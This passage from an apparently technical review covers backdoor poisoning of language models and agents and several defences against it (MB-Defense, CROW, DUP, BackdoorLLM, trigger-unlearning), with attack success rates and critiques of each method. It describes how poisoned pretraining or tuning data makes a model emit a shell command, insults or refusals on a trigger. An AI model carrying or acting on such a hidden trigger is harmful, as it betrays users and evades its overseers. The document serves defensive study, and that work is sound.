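| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
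| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 16.2% given earlier for a rare string at a random position in the prompt is also a percentage of prompts. The corresponding percentage of single answers is 3.3%.

The successes are unevenly spread across prompts. If every answer had the same 1.8% chance of containing the command, the rare string would have worked at least once on about 44% of prompts, but it did so on only 10.5%. On those prompts, about one answer in six contained the command, and an attacker who finds such a prompt can reuse it.

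Models trained without poisoned data never wrote the command, and poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06% of answers to versions of the rare-string tasks without the trigger. The attack is therefore highly specific to the trigger, and the baseline rate accounts for none of the 50.9%.

Later clean training did not weaken the file-path backdoor. In the largest models, it succeeded on 30.2% of prompts after pretraining, 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO. The rate after pretraining was probably low because the base model was unfamiliar with the conversation format. That rate also varied between seeds, from 1.3% to 85.0%.

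The form of the poison also affected the success rate. Some documents imitated conversations in which the agent responded to the trigger with the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. With the file-path trigger and the largest model, the attack succeeded on 3.2% of prompts when the poison was imitated conversations and 92.7% when it was prose. A test that uses only imitated conversations would therefore greatly underestimate the threat. The model also learned a general pattern from the prose, since file paths that were not in the poison worked as well as those that were.

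The finding about 250 documents does not hold for this attack. In all five set-ups with 250 documents, the final agent never wrote the command. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model wrote it for 1.4% of prompts and in 0.07% of individual answers.

More poisoned documents didn't always make the backdoor more effective. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with 50,000 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked on 20.8% of prompts containing the rare string, while models of the same size trained with about ten times as many averaged 4.0%. The first result comes from a single run on a smaller corpus, so chance or the amount of clean text may explain the difference. Even with the same amount of poison, the success rate for the file path trigger in models of this size ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three seeds.

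None of the three clean stages was designed as a backdoor defence, so the results provide an undefended baseline for testing repairs to a poisoned base model that is later trained on clean data. Attack success rate rose with model size in these experiments, but the largest model is very small by current standards, and it is unknown whether the trend continues in larger ones.

### Poison in the instruction-tuning data

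In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) present MB-Defense, a two-stage method that starts from a clean base model and a tuning set that may be poisoned.

In the first stage, the defender adds more poison to the training data by inserting four rare tokens ("mn", "bb", "pt" and "mt"), each into 1% of the examples. The defender pairs each token with its own string of random words as the answer. The model then trains on this data, including any poison from the attacker. This is meant to make the model represent the attacker's trigger and the defender's triggers in a similar way, so that unlearning the defender's triggers also disables the attacker's.

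There is some evidence that this merging happens. After the first stage, the defender's triggers sometimes produced the attacker's behaviour, and the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the random words.

In the second stage, the defender takes 128 trusted examples and trains the model to answer normally even when the input contains one of the defensive triggers. The loss is

L = CE(x, y) − λ · log σ( π(y | x_d) / π(y_d | x_d) )

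*x* is the instruction, *y* the correct answer, *x_d* the instruction with a defensive trigger, and *y_d* the random words. CE is the cross-entropy loss, π is the probability the model gives to an answer, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

This formula is probably missing a logarithm. If the random words are far more likely than the correct answer, the ratio is close to zero, and small changes to it barely affect the loss. The second term would then barely train the model when the defensive backdoor is strongest. Taking the logarithm of the ratio first avoids this, so it is worth checking the code before reimplementing the method.

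Kim and Lee poisoned 20% of Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions with answers, and tested four models, four triggers and two behaviours (insulting the user and refusing to answer). GPT-4o judged the answers to 218 test instructions. MB-Defense reduced the attack success rate to 3.7% or less in all 32 combinations.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B when the attacker wanted the model to produce insults. "Correct" is the share of trigger-free instructions that the model answered correctly. Fine-mixing replaces half of the backdoored model's weights with those of a clean model and then fine-tunes the result.

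| Trigger | ASR, undefended | ASR, MB-Defense | ASR, Fine-mixing | Correct, undefended | Correct, MB-Defense | Correct, Fine-mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 48.6% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 84.9% | 81.2% | 87.6% |
| Syntax | 87.6% | 0.0% | 59.6% | 83.5% | 78.0% | 85.3% |
| Sentence | 82.1% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 80.7% | 78.0% | 86.8% |
| Rewriting by GPT-4o | 60.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 76.6% | 85.5% |

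MB-Defense loses little accuracy compared with the poisoned model, as Kim and Lee emphasise, but it scores 9 to 14 points below a model tuned on clean data, which answered 90.4% correctly. Fine-mixing did about as well against three of the four triggers and kept more accuracy. It needs a clean model, which a defender who starts from a clean base model may already have. On Qwen3-8B, MB-Defense has a clear advantage only against the syntax trigger.

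The syntax trigger has a very high ASR floor for refusals. Llama2-7B tuned on clean data refused 33.0% of prompts with this trigger, compared with 0.9–5.5% for the other three. The automatic paraphrase that adds the trigger often garbles the instruction. In one example, it turns a question about a car's average speed into a statement. After MB-Defense, the model refused only 1.8% of these prompts, far below the floor, so the defence did more than remove the backdoor. It may have made the model answer questions that it can't understand, and a tester should check what those answers contain.

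The number of defensive triggers is critical. These are the ASRs for Qwen3-1.7B when the attacker wanted insults:

| Defensive triggers | Word | Syntax | Sentence | Rewriting by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 7.3% | 43.6% | 95.9% | 94.0% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 78.9% | 81.7% | 97.2% | 38.5% |

With six defensive triggers, the defence raised the word attack's success rate from 7.3% to 78.9%. Kim and Lee suggest that so many triggers taught the model a general rule to respond strangely to anything unusual. Clean accuracy was also highest with four defensive triggers, so a defender might be able to avoid this failure by using clean accuracy to choose the number of triggers, without knowing the attacker's trigger.

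Kim and Lee did not test MB-Defense on an unpoisoned tuning set. The only poison in such a test would be the 4% that the defender introduces, and the second stage would have to remove it completely. A test on clean data should therefore measure how often the four defensive triggers still produce random words, as well as how many instructions the model answers correctly.

### Repairing a downloaded language model

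A user may instead download a language model that someone else has already tuned. *BackdoorLLM* points out that an attacker could train a backdoored model privately and publish it on a platform such as Hugging Face. The user then has no access to the poisoned data and needs a repair that works on the finished model.

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, base their repair on how text passes through the model's layers. They found that a layer's output is usually similar to that of the layer before it, but that a trigger causes abrupt changes in a backdoored model. Their measure of these changes is

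L_cons = average over layers and tokens of [1 − cos(H_l, H_(l−1))]

where H_l is the output of layer *l* for one token. The cosine is 1 when two outputs point in the same direction, so larger changes give a larger loss.

The defender doesn't have the trigger, so CROW instead shifts the numbers that represent the input words slightly in the direction that raises L_cons most. It then runs the model again and adds the new L_cons, multiplied by a weight α, to the ordinary language-modelling loss. Training on 100 clean examples took less than four minutes on one graphics processor.

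The table shows averages over five attacks. "Steering" means the trigger makes the model write with a particular sentiment. Helpfulness is another language model's score, from 0 to 10, for answers to the open-ended questions in MT-Bench.

| Model and behaviour | ASR, undefended | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, CROW | Helpfulness, undefended | Helpfulness, fine-tuning | Helpfulness, CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
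| Llama-2-7B, steering | 33.15% | 10.17% | 0.52% | 2.51 | 5.27 | 3.77 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 84.09% | 66.41% | 4.72% | 4.39 | 4.61 | 4.19 |
| Llama-2-13B, steering | 57.23% | 30.31% | 2.08% | 2.65 | 5.48 | 4.59 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 90.12% | 62.97% | 7.00% | 4.99 | 4.79 | 4.56 |
| Mistral-7B, steering | 53.33% | 42.51% | 1.81% | 3.41 | 5.30 | 3.93 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 85.28% | 78.36% | 1.72% | 5.18 | 5.11 | 4.54 |

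CROW removes far more of these attacks than plain fine-tuning on clean examples. For steering, helpfulness scores rose after both treatments, but in every row they were 0.2 to 1.5 points lower with CROW than with plain fine-tuning. The improvement therefore probably comes from the clean examples rather than from CROW's extra loss term.

The right repair strength, α, also depended on the behaviour. With the usual α, the word trigger still made Llama-2-7B refuse 19.63% of the time, and raising α by 1 brought this below 3%. A defender who doesn't know whether to expect refusals or biased opinions can't make that adjustment.

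Min, Pham and colleagues also applied CROW to a clean Llama-2-7B. With the strongest setting, the success rate of prompts designed to bypass the model's safety training fell from 63% to 29%. They did not measure how helpful the clean model remained, but a backdoored code model scored 3.23 for helpfulness with the same setting, compared with 3.95 with the recommended one. They also did not test attackers who design the poison to avoid abrupt changes between layers.

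In *DUP*, Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025) first look for inputs that contain a trigger and then make the model unlearn its response to them. Their detector combines two scores. One measures how far an input's internal representation is from those of clean examples, using the three layers that best separate the classes. The other measures how much of the change from layer to layer is in a single direction, and they take a high share as a sign of a trigger.

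The repair copies the backdoored model and trains small added modules in the copy, called the student, to minimise

L = −λ₁ · KL(student, original) + λ₂ · CE

KL measures how much the student's predictions differ from the original model's on the flagged inputs, and CE is the ordinary loss on trusted clean examples. Training therefore increases this difference while keeping the student accurate on clean inputs.

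Hu and colleagues tested language models with about 3 billion parameters, but only on classification. On SST-2 film reviews with four kinds of trigger, ASR fell to between 0.00% and 1.43%. Some of these rates are suspiciously low. With Qwen 3B and the sentence trigger, the repaired model classified only 83.53% of ordinary reviews correctly, yet it gave the attacker's label to none of the triggered reviews from outside the target class.

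There are two likely explanations. The model may have become less likely to predict the target class, even without the trigger, in which case it would misclassify about a third of the ordinary reviews in that class. Or the trigger may now push the model towards the opposite label, since with two classes that is the only way to differ from the original. In that case, the backdoor would be reversed rather than removed. A tester can distinguish between these explanations by measuring accuracy on the target class with and without the trigger.

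Using DUP on a clean model carries a similar risk. Hu and colleagues set the detector's threshold so that it flags about 5% of clean inputs. If the model has no backdoor, every flagged input is a false alarm, and the repair trains the model to reject answers, most of which are correct. The loss on trusted examples may limit the damage, but measuring this effect would require running DUP on a clean model.

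### One comparison of seven defences

*BackdoorLLM* tests seven defences on backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B. The table covers six of them and shows averages over five attacks for two behaviours, refusing ordinary requests and answering harmful ones (jailbreaking). The seventh defence, which uses a judge model to look for suspicious prompts, had trouble detecting the refusal attacks.

| Defence | ASR, refusal | ASR, jailbreaking |
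|---|---|---|
| None | 84.09% | 84.24% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 37.99% | 83.82% |
| Storing the weights less precisely | 81.50% | 83.03% |
| Pruning | 27.20% | 85.66% |
| Changing how the model picks words | 18.05% | 83.57% |
| CleanGen | 0.09% | 42.22% |
| CROW | 4.66% | 85.62% |

The undefended jailbreaking figure comes from the benchmark's main table of attacks. Its table of defences gives 96.14% instead, but the undefended figures there are identical to the main table's results for sentiment classification, a different task, and are most likely a copying error. They make every defence look about 12 points better than it is. Compared with the main table's figure, five of the six defences had no noticeable effect on jailbreaking.

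CleanGen uses a second model as a reference to replace suspicious words while the backdoored model generates text. It leaves the backdoor in the weights and has to run for every answer. With CleanGen, jailbreaking attacks still succeeded 42.22% of the time, but the backdoored models also answered an average of 33.26% of harmful requests without a trigger. The trigger may therefore account for up to about nine percentage points, and the rest comes from weak safety training.

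The repair data may explain the contrast between the two behaviours. Clean examples of helpful answers teach a model not to refuse ordinary requests, which counteracts the refusal attack, but they don't teach it to reject harmful ones. *BackdoorLLM* suggests that fine-tuning can even weaken a model's existing safety training. A tester could check whether the repair data is the cause by adding examples of appropriate refusals to it.

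Fine-tuning, pruning and reduced precision gave very different results in the CROW experiments of Min and colleagues. The undefended refusal rates for Llama-2-7B are the same in both studies for all five attacks, so the backdoored models were probably the same too:

| Defence | ASR for refusal in *BackdoorLLM* | ASR for refusal in *CROW* |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 37.99% | 66.41% |
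| Pruning | 27.20% | 63.42% |
| Storing the weights less precisely | 81.50% | 39.52% |
| CROW | 4.66% | 4.72% |

Reduced precision was the best of the three simple defences in one study and the worst in the other. The settings must have differed, and they mattered more than which of these defences was used. CROW's result is much more consistent, although some researchers worked on both papers.

### Unlearning known triggers to remove unknown ones

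A defender who can't find the attacker's trigger could plant a new one and make the model unlearn it, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning one backdoor also removes another, using six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families.

Each model had up to eight backdoors, most of them triggered by three unusual words. Two switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two produced a fixed sentence, and two changed the text to capitals or lower case. To remove one backdoor, the researchers put its trigger into 1% of a set of web texts, left the rest of each text unchanged and trained the model for 20 steps of about four million tokens each. A control run used the same kind of texts without triggers.

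In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German, capitals or lower-case trigger also suppressed the French one, but the two fixed-sentence backdoors remained almost fully effective when the researchers removed any of the other six. The control run changed hardly any of the attack success rates, so training on clean text was not enough to remove the backdoors.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activity of every part *l* of the model. For removals *i* and *j*, their distance is

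CASD = Σ_l | d_i(l) − d_j(l) |

where d_i(l) is the average size of the change that removal *i* causes in part *l* on texts with the trigger being studied. Across the six models, the rank correlation between this distance and the remaining ASR was about 0.7 to 0.96. The closer a removal came to the changes caused by directly unlearning a trigger, the less that trigger still worked.

The correlation does not show that similar changes cause the suppression. Once a trigger stops working, the model's activity on texts with that trigger will be closer to the activity of a model that has unlearned it. The measure also compares only the size of the changes, so two removals could change the activity in opposite directions and still have a distance of zero.

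The proposed defence needs a more realistic test. All eight triggers had nearly the same form, and the model may have just learned to ignore three strange words in a row. When the researchers changed the positive-text trigger to ten owl emojis, unlearning the French trigger had little effect on the emoji trigger. Unlearning the emojis did weaken the French trigger, so transfer can work in only one direction. In a proper test, one team would plant a backdoor and another would choose the defensive triggers without knowing the backdoor's form or behaviour.

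### Measuring damage to written answers

Bouger and colleagues also checked whether their models still performed well on multiple-choice tests. These are the scores on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge:

| Model | Original | After planting the backdoors | After clean control training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 54.0% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.7% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
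| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 62.6% | 62.8% |
| Gaperon-8B | 43.3% | 50.0% | 49.8% |

The paper attributes the changes in the second column to the extra training on web text rather than to the backdoors. This is plausible, but the backdoors were planted in the same stage as the 50 steps of extra training. Separating the two effects would require an otherwise identical model trained for the same 50 steps without poisoned data. In the control run, which measured clean training by itself, these scores changed by no more than 0.3 points. But clean training is not always harmless, since it lowered the smallest Llama model's score from 36.4% to 33.9%.

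A model can seem better or worse depending on the test. Qwen3-8B lost almost five points on MMLU but gained more than two on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Averaging the two scores would hide much of the MMLU loss.

All of these tests share a weakness, because the model only has to score the right option above the others and never has to write an answer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* contains an extreme example. Straight after pretraining, the largest models scored about 58% on multiple-choice tests but almost zero when they had to write a shell command, because they had not yet learned the conversation format. A repair could cause a milder version of this problem, in which the model keeps its knowledge but writes worse answers.

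Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, can also fail to reflect such damage. In *BackdoorLLM*, CROW left the average perplexity of the refusal models unchanged at 7.66. In the CROW paper's tests on what appear to be the same models, the helpfulness score fell from 4.39 to 4.19 after CROW, compared with 4.61 after plain fine-tuning.

The company should therefore have the repaired assistant answer real customer questions and carry out real tasks in an isolated test environment. People or a judge model can compare its answers with the unrepaired assistant's, with neither set labelled. The company should repeat this test on a never-poisoned assistant before and after the repair. It should check refusals of harmful requests separately, since a more obliging assistant may score higher for helpfulness while becoming less safe.
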